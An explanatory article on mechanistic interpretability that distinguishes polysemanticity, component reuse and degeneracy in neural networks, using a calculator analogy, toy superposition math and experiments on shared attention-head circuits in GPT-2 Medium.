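# Polysemanticity, component reuse and degeneracy: three relations between the parts of a network and what they do

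## One unit with many meanings, one circuit with many tasks, many circuits with one behavior

Polysemanticity, component reuse and degeneracy are three relations between the parts of a neural network and what those parts do. In polysemanticity, one small unit responds to several unrelated things. In component reuse, one working part contributes to several tasks. In degeneracy, structurally different sets of parts can each produce the same behavior. The terms belong to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by working out what happens inside it. The field borrowed the word "degeneracy" from biology.

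Polysemanticity, component reuse and degeneracy all conflict with the hope that the parts of a network would match its jobs one to one. This makes them easy to confuse, but an experiment that establishes one usually does little to establish the others, because the three connect different things and require different tests.

### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers call this list the residual stream. The transformer's layers contain two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP blocks, which take their input from the stream and add their output back to it (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron)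 block, which some papers call a feed-forward network, processes each token's list separately.

MLP blocks consist of neurons, and a neuron is the usual example of a unit, the smallest part that has an activation value. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. The block receives a list of numbers, h. Each neuron has its own column of input weights, w, and its activation is a = f(h · w), where f is a fixed function. The block then multiplies a by the neuron's row of output weights and adds the result to its output. The input weights therefore determine what activates the neuron, while the output weights determine how its activation affects later computation, and the two need not match.

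A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the plural number of a subject. Some features line up with a single neuron, but often a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A task is a kind of problem that an experimenter sets, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and a behavior is the pattern of outputs to be explained. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections among them, that produces a specified behavior. In practice, researchers accept circuits that reproduce the behavior imperfectly. Makou and colleagues count as a circuit any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and they acknowledge that the circuit found depends on the method used to find it.

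### Ablation and patching

Experimenters interfere with a part to learn what it contributes. Ablation removes that contribution. The crudest method sets the part's activation to zero, so that a neuron's output weights add nothing. Mean ablation instead holds the part at its average value over some set of inputs; *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes a separate average for each position in the text. Experimenters use the mean because zero may be a value that the part rarely or never takes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, remarks that researchers generally do not regard zero ablation as principled unless zero is the unit's default.

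Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Mueller explains it with verb agreement. A model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The experimenter runs the model on "The managers", saves one component's activation, and then runs the model on "The manager" with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the output shifts toward "are", the component affects the verb's number. Putting an activation from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, while restoring the normal activation in an altered run tests whether it is sufficient.

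### What stands at each end

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A neuron that responds to both dogs and wolves may not qualify, because it may simply represent canines. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Component reuse means that one component or circuit contributes to several tasks, whether it performs the same operation in each task or different ones.

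In degeneracy, several structurally different circuits produce the same behavior but differ in what else they do. Two circuits rarely give exactly the same outputs, so calling their behavior the same requires a tolerance, and a count of circuits means little without it. *ApproxBrain* (2026) studied network models that follow a nervous system's wiring diagram. When the search allowed a performance loss of at most 0.05, it found a single smallest circuit that sufficed. When it allowed 0.10, at least three distinct sets of 148 or 149 neurons sufficed.

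Polysemanticity concerns what a part represents, whereas component reuse and degeneracy concern what parts contribute. An experimenter can find signs of polysemanticity just by presenting many inputs and recording which ones activate a unit. But the experimenter cannot establish from recordings alone that a component helps with a task, or that a circuit could produce a behavior without some other circuit.

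What a feature represents can differ measurably from what it contributes to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) scores descriptions of features by how accurately they identify what triggers a feature and by how well they capture the effect of activating it. Descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly typically scored better than others on triggers and worse on effects. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that activates on "on" and on certain verbs but whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of", which a list of its triggers would not have suggested. For other features, triggers and effects agree. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) measures this agreement as the fraction of a feature's top triggering tokens that are also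 among the tokens it most promotes.

### The biologists' terms

Biologists have names for the two relations that concern contribution. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, use "multifunctionality" or "pluripotentiality" for the capacity of a single component to serve multiple functions, and "degeneracy" for the ability of structurally different components to carry out the same or similar functions. Kelso (2012), in *Multistability and metastability*, calls multifunctionality the complement of degeneracy. The jaw, tongue and teeth are multifunctional because they serve for both speaking and chewing. Writing is an example of degeneracy because a person can do it with a pen in the hand or with one attached to the big toe.

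Biologists call component reuse multifunctionality. Neither multifunctionality nor degeneracy matches polysemanticity, because both terms describe what a part does for the system without specifying what activates it. Biologists also use the terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In *Degeneracy in the emergence of spike-triggered average of hippocampal pyramidal neurons*, Jain and Narayanan (2020) add that degeneracy implies that one structure can also take part in a different function in another context, so their use of the word covers component reuse as well.

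Redundant parts are duplicates that do the same thing in all conditions, like the engines of a twin-engine boat (an example from *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a review of the immune system). Degenerate parts differ in structure and do the same thing only in some conditions, like a boat's sails and oars.

### A small arithmetic device

Imagine a calculator that can add two numbers, subtract one number from another, total a list, average a list, and multiply.

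The device has a memory cell that lights up in two cases. When the user presses the plus key, the cell lights if the units add up to more than nine and the device has to carry, as in 27 + 15. When the user presses the minus key, the cell lights if the result is below zero and the display needs a negative sign, as in 3 − 8. Only the choice of key determines whether a lit cell means "carry needed" or "negative sign", and because these two meanings are unrelated, the cell is polysemantic.

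The device also has a routine that adds the numbers in a list. Given 4, 9 and 11, it returns 24. If the user wants the total, the device displays 24, and if the user wants the average, it divides 24 by three and displays 8. The routine performs the same operation for both tasks, which is an example of component reuse.

The device has two routes for computing products. A stored table holds every product up to 20 × 20, including 17 × 6 = 102. A separate routine reaches 102 by repeated addition (17, 34, 51, 68, 85, 102). The device checks the table first and runs the routine only if it finds no entry. The two routes have little structure in common but give the same answer to this problem, so the device is degenerate with respect to 17 × 6.

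The design deliberately keeps these parts apart, though few real networks will have parts this separate. The list routine and the multiplying routine each do their own carrying, without using the memory cell, and the multiplying routine does not call the list routine.

A designer could remove any one of the three relations and keep the other two, so no two of them guarantee the third. Giving the negative sign its own cell would end polysemanticity, but totals and averages would still share the adding routine, and there would still be two ways to compute 17 × 6. Building a separate adding routine for averages would end that sharing, but the original cell would still have two meanings and the product would still have two routes. Erasing the table would leave only one way to multiply, without changing the cell or the adding routine.

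### Deleting the parts

Suppose an experimenter who does not know the design deletes one part at a time. Deleting the cell means holding it dark, and deleting the adding routine means making it return zero.

| Part deleted | 27 + 15 | 3 − 8 | Total of 4, 9, 11 | Average of 4, 9, 11 | 17 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | −5 | 24 | 8 | 102 |
| Memory cell | 32 | 5 | 24 | 8 | 102 |
| Adding routine | 42 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 102 |
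| Product table | 42 | −5 | 24 | 8 | 102 |
| Repeated-addition routine | 42 | −5 | 24 | 8 | 102 |
| Both product routes | 42 | −5 | 24 | 8 | no answer |

Damage to two abilities does not show whether a component is polysemantic or reused. Losing the cell causes two faults, and so does losing the adding routine. With the left-hand column covered, an experimenter could not tell which of these rows belonged to a unit with two meanings and which to a routine with one operation and two uses.

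Recording the cell shows that it lights up for carries and for negative results, and following the adding routine shows that it sums a list in both tasks. If an experimenter patches the cell by saving its value during 3 − 8 and putting it into the calculation of 21 + 15, the display shows 46 instead of 36, because the value that meant a negative sign in the first calculation acts as a carry in the second.

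In the device as described, the cell is also reused, since two keys depend on it. But that is a separate fact about the wiring and does not follow from the cell's having two meanings. If the display were rewired to take its negative sign from somewhere else, and the cell still lit up for negative results, the cell would be exactly as polysemantic as before, but deleting it would cause only one fault.

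*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes a much larger version of the table above, reporting for every pair of tasks how much accuracy on one drops when the circuit for the other is ablated. These results are direct evidence about reuse because they show where damage to one task's circuit harms another task. They don't show what the shared part does in each task or what its units represent.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the same treatment to a simulation of a real chip, the processor of an early Atari games console. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while removing some others stopped only one. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, and have no special connection with any game.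 Jonas and Kording, who knew the chip's design, therefore call it grossly misleading to interpret a transistor as a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only that game fails without it.

In another 1,565 cases, removing the transistor had no effect. Those transistors were not necessarily idle, because another part may be able to do the work of the one removed. Deleting either the product table or the repeated-addition routine causes no fault, but with both gone the device cannot multiply 17 by 6. In the intact device, the table supplied every answer and the routine was unused. A harmless deletion therefore does not show whether the deleted part was in use or only available as a backup.

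Mueller traces the difficulty to the logic of ablation and patching, which are both used to test whether an effect would have been different had its cause been different. Where several causes are each sufficient for the effect, changing one of them may not alter it. Researchers studying brain damage met the problem earlier. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, point out that damage to only one of several sufficient systems might not impair a patient's performance. According to *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*, people also have something like the calculator's two routes when they read a familiar word aloud, since they can recognize the whole word or apply rules that link spelling to sound.

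When a deletion does no harm, we also can't tell from that alone whether the surviving route is a duplicate or a different mechanism. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, argue that redundancy can be distinguished from degeneracy only by changing the conditions, never by observations in a single context. The calculator can be tested with 23 × 6, which lies outside its table. With the table deleted, it still displays 138, but with the repeated-addition routine deleted, it has no answer. If the second route were a spare copy of the table, the calculator would have no answer in either case.

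## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and what superposition explains

The image classifier InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested whether the neuron detects some subtle property that cats and cars share. They used feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image until it strongly excites a chosen neuron. The images for this neuron contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that connected them.

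Such neurons are common. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show another in InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles. They also show one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends a good deal on how widely one tests it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They took 21 compound terms such as "social security", which the models receive as two separate tokens, and searched for neurons that fire on the whole term but not on either word in other contexts. Many neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text the same neurons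 also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires both for "prime factors" and for "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"). This would not have been clear from its 20 strongest responses over 10 billion tokens, because 16 of them were to the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe".

Tests can also exaggerate polysemanticity. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to involve different concepts may share a word form. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about loans may only be detecting the word. This concern does not apply to "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no word in common, or to the neuron for cats and cars.

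### More features than dimensions

Olah and colleagues based the term "superposition" on a different observation. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no car neuron of its own. The network thus separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

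In 2020 this was a guess based on the weights of one network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in very small networks trained on artificial data. Because they had chosen the features, they could count how many a network represented.

Their model starts from a list of feature values, f, with one number for each feature and a zero for each feature that is absent. Every feature i has a direction w_i in the layer's activation space, and these directions are the columns of a matrix W. The layer's activations are then

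h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

In other words, each feature that is present adds its own direction, scaled by its strength. To read feature i back out, the simplest method takes the dot product of h with w_i. If all the directions have length 1, this gives

w_i · h = f_i + the sum, over every other feature j, of f_j (w_i · w_j).

The first term is the value we want. The rest is interference from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_i. Perpendicular directions don't overlap, so they cause no interference. But a layer with m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of them must overlap.

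Overlaps can be small in a wide layer because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This makes superposition plausible for large networks. Overlaps are much harder to keep small in two dimensions, so the mechanism is easier to see there.

### Three colors in two dimensions

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses color as an illustration. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions to represent red, green and blue. It can give red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). These point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and any two have a dot product of −1/2.

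If red is active at strength 1 and the others are absent, then h = (1, 0), and the dot products are 1 for red and −1/2 each for green and blue. The negative numbers are interference. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes them, so the final reading is red 1, green 0, blue 0, which matches the input exactly.

When red and green are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to h = (1/2, √3/2). The reading for red is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 because interference from green subtracts 1/2, and interference from red reduces green's reading by the same amount. Blue gets −1/2 from each of them, and the ReLU sets the resulting −1 to zero.

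| Active at strength 1 | h | Red, green, blue before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two colors equally active, the readout still identifies the right ones but gives each at half strength. If their strengths differ, the weaker color can be lost. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, green's reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero.

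These errors come from the readout, since the layer still holds the information. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, if no more than two colors are ever active, every mixture has its own point in the plane, so a more elaborate decoder could recover it exactly. If all three can be active, no decoder can recover every mixture, because some mixtures share a point. Equal amounts of the three cancel to (0, 0), the same point as no color, and a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0).

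Superposition has made both of the layer's units polysemantic. The first goes up with red and down with green and blue, while the second goes up with green and down with blue. Some polysemanticity was unavoidable because the layer represents three colors with only two units. Gurnee and colleagues call this the pigeonhole principle. If a layer of n neurons responds to far more than n features, the neurons must on average respond to more than one each.

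### Why sharing pays when features are rare

The triangle works well when one color is active and badly when several are, so whether it is worth using depends on how often features are active at the same time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension, in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each active (1) with probability p and inactive (0) otherwise, independently of each other. The layer has a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder computes the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is correct unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case h = 0, so the decoder outputs 0 for both.

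Shi and colleagues score the decoder by explained variance, R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the feature's average. For each feature,

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p).

R² is about 0.89 if each feature is active one time in ten, and about 0.99 if each is active one time in a hundred. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another, never does better than 1/2, because half of the variance of h comes from the other feature, however rare both are. Without a nonlinear step, the decoder cannot use the fact that a positive h almost certainly means "first feature on, second feature off". A linear test can therefore give a low score to a feature that the layer does represent.

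The alternative to sharing is to store one feature perfectly and drop the other. If the decoder always reads the dropped feature as 0, it is wrong with probability p, which gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing gives a total expected squared error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a fiftyfold difference.

Elhage and colleagues' experiments showed that training can find such an arrangement. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with heavier penalties for errors on the more important features. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored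 four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one line, as in the one-dimensional example. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU kept only as many features as they had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

Elhage and colleagues explain these results as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the harm from interference. In a linear network, interference between two features with directions w_i and w_j adds a loss proportional to (w_i · w_j)², so a negative overlap is as harmful as a positive one. With a ReLU and only one feature active, the loss becomes proportional to ReLU(w_j · w_i + b_j)², where b_j is an adjustable bias, and a negative overlap adds no loss. A negative bias can also cancel the interference from a small positive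 overlap, but it weakens correct readings. For example, neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, which at length 1 gives an overlap of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would cancel that interference but would also reduce a correct reading of 1 to 0.69.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this sharing as an allocation of dimensions. It assigns each feature a fraction of a dimension, which is 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others and less if it overlaps with any of them. By this measure, each color in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the 2 dimensions available. In the paper's analysis, a feature may get a full dimension, a fraction of one or nothing, depending on its importance and on how the feature values are distributed.

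Toy networks show that superposition can arise and under what conditions, but not how common it is elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear what to generalize to real networks. The best early evidence from a real language model comes from the compound terms in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from one layer that all fire for "social security". Each also fires for many other things, sometimes more strongly, but those things differ between neurons. When they summed the three activations, "social security" therefore stood out almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Phrases suit this kind of coding because there are very many of them and only one two-word phrase can end at a given token.

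A group of neurons can also outperform any single neuron through what Gurnee and colleagues call composition. A model might have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. Together they would pick out living female soccer players, although each has a single clear meaning. Composition is a less convincing explanation in the "social security" case, because each of those neurons fires for many unrelated phrases. The weights also suggest superposition. Recovering phrases from superposition should require large input weights and strongly negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found that combination mostly in the early layers, where these neurons are.

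### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Gurnee and colleagues write that polysemanticity "is a consequence of" superposition. Superposition does lead to polysemanticity, but the phrase is easily read as saying that polysemanticity always comes from superposition, and many people do treat the two words as synonyms. The pigeonhole argument shows only that having too many features leads to neurons with several meanings, not that such neurons always result from having too many features.

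Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as an example with two features and two neurons shows. Suppose the first feature has the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) and the second has (−1/√2, 1/√2). At strength 1, the first feature alone gives both neurons an activation of about 0.71, and the second alone gives them about −0.71 and 0.71. Each neuron responds to both features, so if the features are unrelated, both neurons are polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the dot product with the first direction returns the first feature exactly, whatever the value of the second, and there is no interference for a ReLU to remove. The layer has as many dimensions as features, and rotating the axes by 45° gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do that for three colors in a plane.

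*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, likewise notes that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are as many neurons as features, if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. How often this happens depends on the layer. In the residual stream, no axis is special, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with the axes. In an MLP block, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with neurons. This effect is weak, though, if features rarely occur together, because a misaligned pair then seldom causes an error.

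Sometimes a calculation itself calls for mixing. Consider a network with one hidden layer that has to multiply x by y. Its neurons can only add up weighted inputs and apply a ReLU, but it can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For 7 × 3 this gives 25 − 4 = 21. The network can approximate each square with straight segments, and each segment needs a neuron that takes in x + y or x − y. An observer who varies x and y one at a time will find a neuron that becomes active when either is large, and may well conclude that it has two unrelated meanings. Neuroscientists would call such a response mixed selectivity. There is no superposition, because the problem has only two dimensions.

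One could fairly object that x + y is a valid feature, and that under that description the neuron has one meaning. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends heavily on the observer's list of features. Elhage and colleagues allow for features that people do not yet understand, such as an important chemical structure in a network that predicts how proteins fold. Someone without the concept of that structure could think that a neuron detecting it responds to unrelated things.

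Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes how this happens in networks with more than enough neurons to give each feature its own, and calls the result incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the weights are random, so for every feature some neuron happens to respond slightly more strongly than the others. Training amplifies that difference. If training also favors sparse activations, as it does with certain kinds of regularization and noise, that neuron tends to become the only one that represents the feature. Occasionally the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, and it may end up representing both.

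With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so we should expect about n²/(2m) such collisions. For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, that is about 50, even though giving each feature its own neuron would leave nine in ten neurons unused. The layer would need around half a million neurons before the expected number fell to one.

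About half of the collisions should survive training. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, the readout can't distinguish them, and training removes one of them from the neuron. If they push it in opposite directions, a ReLU readout can distinguish them by sign, as in the example of two features in one dimension, so there is no pressure to separate them. This predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed fairly well with the prediction, which falls from 64 to 4 over that range. But the inputs in these experiments contained only one feature at a time. Colliding features that sometimes occurred together would cause errors, and training would probably separate more of them.

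Whether two features that share one neuron in opposite directions are in superposition depends on the definition. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt requires overlapping directions and accurate recovery, and it would count this pair. But the layer as a whole does not represent more features than it has dimensions, and a shortage of dimensions cannot explain why the features share a neuron when most of the neurons are idle.

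### How much superposition accounts for

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemanticity of a trained model. Superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers see in practice. The other explanations fit some cases poorly. For example, it is hard to think of a calculation that would require a network to mix dog noses with metal poles. Clear demonstrations of polysemanticity without superposition also come from small artificial networks. It is therefore reasonable to treat superposition as the working hypothesis, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* does, but a list of the things that excite a neuron is not enough to show that superposition is the cause.

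A direct measurement would require counting the features in a trained layer and comparing that count with the layer's number of dimensions. The most ambitious attempts to list features use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions. Many of the directions had recognizable meanings. For example, one became active for both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

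This is what one would hope to find if the layer were in superposition, but it is not a count of the model's features. The researchers chose the number of directions in advance, and about 65% of those in the largest set were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so must still greatly outnumber the layer's dimensions, but one feature of the model may be split among several of them. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell whether their features capture the model's own computations.

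### What a count of features leaves out

Even with a perfect count, we could only compare the number of features with the number of dimensions. In the color example, the matrix W determines how much green leaks into the reading for red, but not whether later layers use red to recognize fire engines, to judge whether a tomato is ripe, or for nothing. The network could start using the same layer for a second task without any change to W. We also can't tell from W whether another route through the network could produce the same answers.

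A feature can be readable without being used. Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, proved that whether any two inputs to a suitable layer with random weights are active together can be read from that layer. The layer hasn't been trained, so no later part of a network can have learned to depend on that information.

The theory comes closest to component reuse where it deals with computing new features rather than storing given ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of a larger number of features. With an ordinary squared-error penalty, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. It handled all of them when the penalty weighted large errors more heavily, though its outputs were somewhat weaker. Each feature used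 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the experimenters transplanted one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tried.

It took an intervention to confirm that those neurons contribute to several computations. But the computations all belong to one task, and the result is about how many functions fit into 50 neurons. It does not show whether an attention head has several functions, although researchers often call such heads "polysemantic" too.

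We also can't tell how much a network relies on a neuron from how clean the neuron's meaning is. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost exclusively on French text and appear to have just that one meaning. Ablating one such neuron increased prediction error on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model they studied, but by only 0.2% in the largest. As with the calculator's two routes to a product, we can't tell from the small increase whether the model made little use of the neuron or whether other neurons made up for its absence.

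## One attention circuit used for two language tasks

In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. A common criticism of such work is that each circuit explains only the task it was found in. If a model had a separate circuit for every task, a full list of its circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) therefore looked for the parts of this circuit in a second task. It used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads, because GPT-2 Small did poorly on the second task.

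### Naming the indirect object

The prompt in the first task describes Matthew and Robert enjoying themselves at school, then ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The model has to complete it with "Matthew", the indirect object, and not "Robert", the subject, which appears twice. GPT-2 Medium ranked the indirect object above the subject for every test sentence.

The circuit finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name. At the second "Robert", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Robert", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both kinds of head signal that the name has occurred before. At the end of the text, inhibition heads pass this signal to the mover heads, which copy whatever they attend to into the prediction. The signal makes the mover heads attend less to "Robert", so they attend mostly to "Matthew" and make that name more likely.

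GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, which makes the model less likely to predict the tokens the head attends to. In this task it attends to the second "Robert" and contributes more than any other head to the model's preference for "Matthew".

Ordinary patching would not separate these steps, because a change to one head can reach the output directly or through any later head. Merullo and colleagues used path patching, which tests one connection at a time. They ran the model on two texts that differed only in who gave the ring. They inserted one head's output from the first run into the second and measured the effect on a chosen receiver, holding all later heads except any receivers at their values from the second run. They found the mover heads by using the output as the receiver, then the inhibition heads by using the mover heads as receivers, and then the heads that detect repetition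 by using the inhibition heads as receivers. They did not hold the MLP blocks fixed, so the circuit for this task consists of attention heads only.

### Naming a color

In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt gives a worked example, lists three more objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the color of one of them, such as the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

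Duplicate-token and induction heads again detect a repeated word, here "pencil". The repetition now helps identify the answer, whereas in the first task it marks the name to avoid. Content-gatherer heads replace the inhibition heads. They attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mainly to the words "pencil" and "color", and pass information about which object the question is about to the mover heads. The mover heads then copy that object's color.

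| Step | Indirect object | Colored Objects | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | "Robert" | "pencil" | Mostly the same |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads steer them toward "blue" | Different |
| Copy the answer | "Matthew" | "blue" | Mostly the same |
| Make a wrong answer less likely | Negative mover head acts on "Robert" | No significant contribution | Only in the first circuit |

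Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content-gatherer heads by blocking the heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads for each circuit. The two circuits shared 25 heads. The indirect-object circuit also had three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and the Colored Objects circuit also had three content-gatherer heads. The circuits therefore shared 25 of the 32 heads found in either one, or 78%.

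Two sets of 29 and 28 heads picked at random from the model's 384 would share about two on average. An unrelated task gives a better comparison than chance, because some heads may help with almost any text. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year after 1732. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for this task has essentially no overlap with the indirect-object circuit, either in its heads or in what they do. In GPT-2 Medium there is a little overlap. Of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, three induction heads also contribute to both of the other tasks, and one mover head also contributes to Colored Objects. MLP blocks do most of the number comparison.

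High overlap is therefore not automatic. But Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the other task's, so the 78% overlap is not an estimate of how much two tasks typically share.

### Turning four heads toward the wrong colors

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects too, but they don't help. They spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the worked example, without favoring the wrong colors. Patching them slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is idle.

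To make these heads act as they do in the indirect-object task, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend. A negative mover head makes whatever it attends to less likely, so making it attend to the two wrong colors was almost certain to raise accuracy. One of the inhibition heads also has some direct effect on the output, though too little to explain the improvement.

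The more informative result concerns the mover heads, which the experimenters did not alter. If the inhibition heads affect them as they do in the indirect-object task, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colors and contribute more to the correct answer. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, their attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. Among all the unaltered heads, those with the largest direct effect on the answer before the intervention also tended to show the largest increase in that effect (a rank correlation of 0.69).

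This is better evidence of a shared operation than the 78% overlap, because a head belongs to both circuits if disturbing it affects both tasks, even if it does something different in each. The intervention tested a specific prediction, based on sentences about people's names, about how one group of heads would affect another. The prediction could have failed, since the mover heads might not have responded to a signal about colors. Accuracy might still have risen in that case because of the negative mover head.

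Still, the experimenters had to put the inhibition heads into a state that they do not reach on their own in this task. The result shows that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colors when it receives a suitable input, but not that GPT-2 Medium normally uses it to answer questions about colors. The unaltered model reuses only the detection of repetition and the copying.

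### The same operation on new material

A mover head copies names in one task and colors in the other. To check that the operation was the same, Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly a head attended to a word with how much its output favored that word. The two rose together for both names and colors, so the head performs the same copying operation in both tasks, much as the calculator uses the same adding routine to find a total or an average.

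A component could also do different things in different tasks. Suppose a head copied names in one task and marked the ends of sentences in another. It would count toward the overlap just as a mover head does, but we would learn nothing about its role in the second task by studying it in the first. If the head performs the same operation in both tasks, what we learn from names also helps explain colors. Whether the operation is the same therefore matters for the criticism that circuits are too narrow to be useful.

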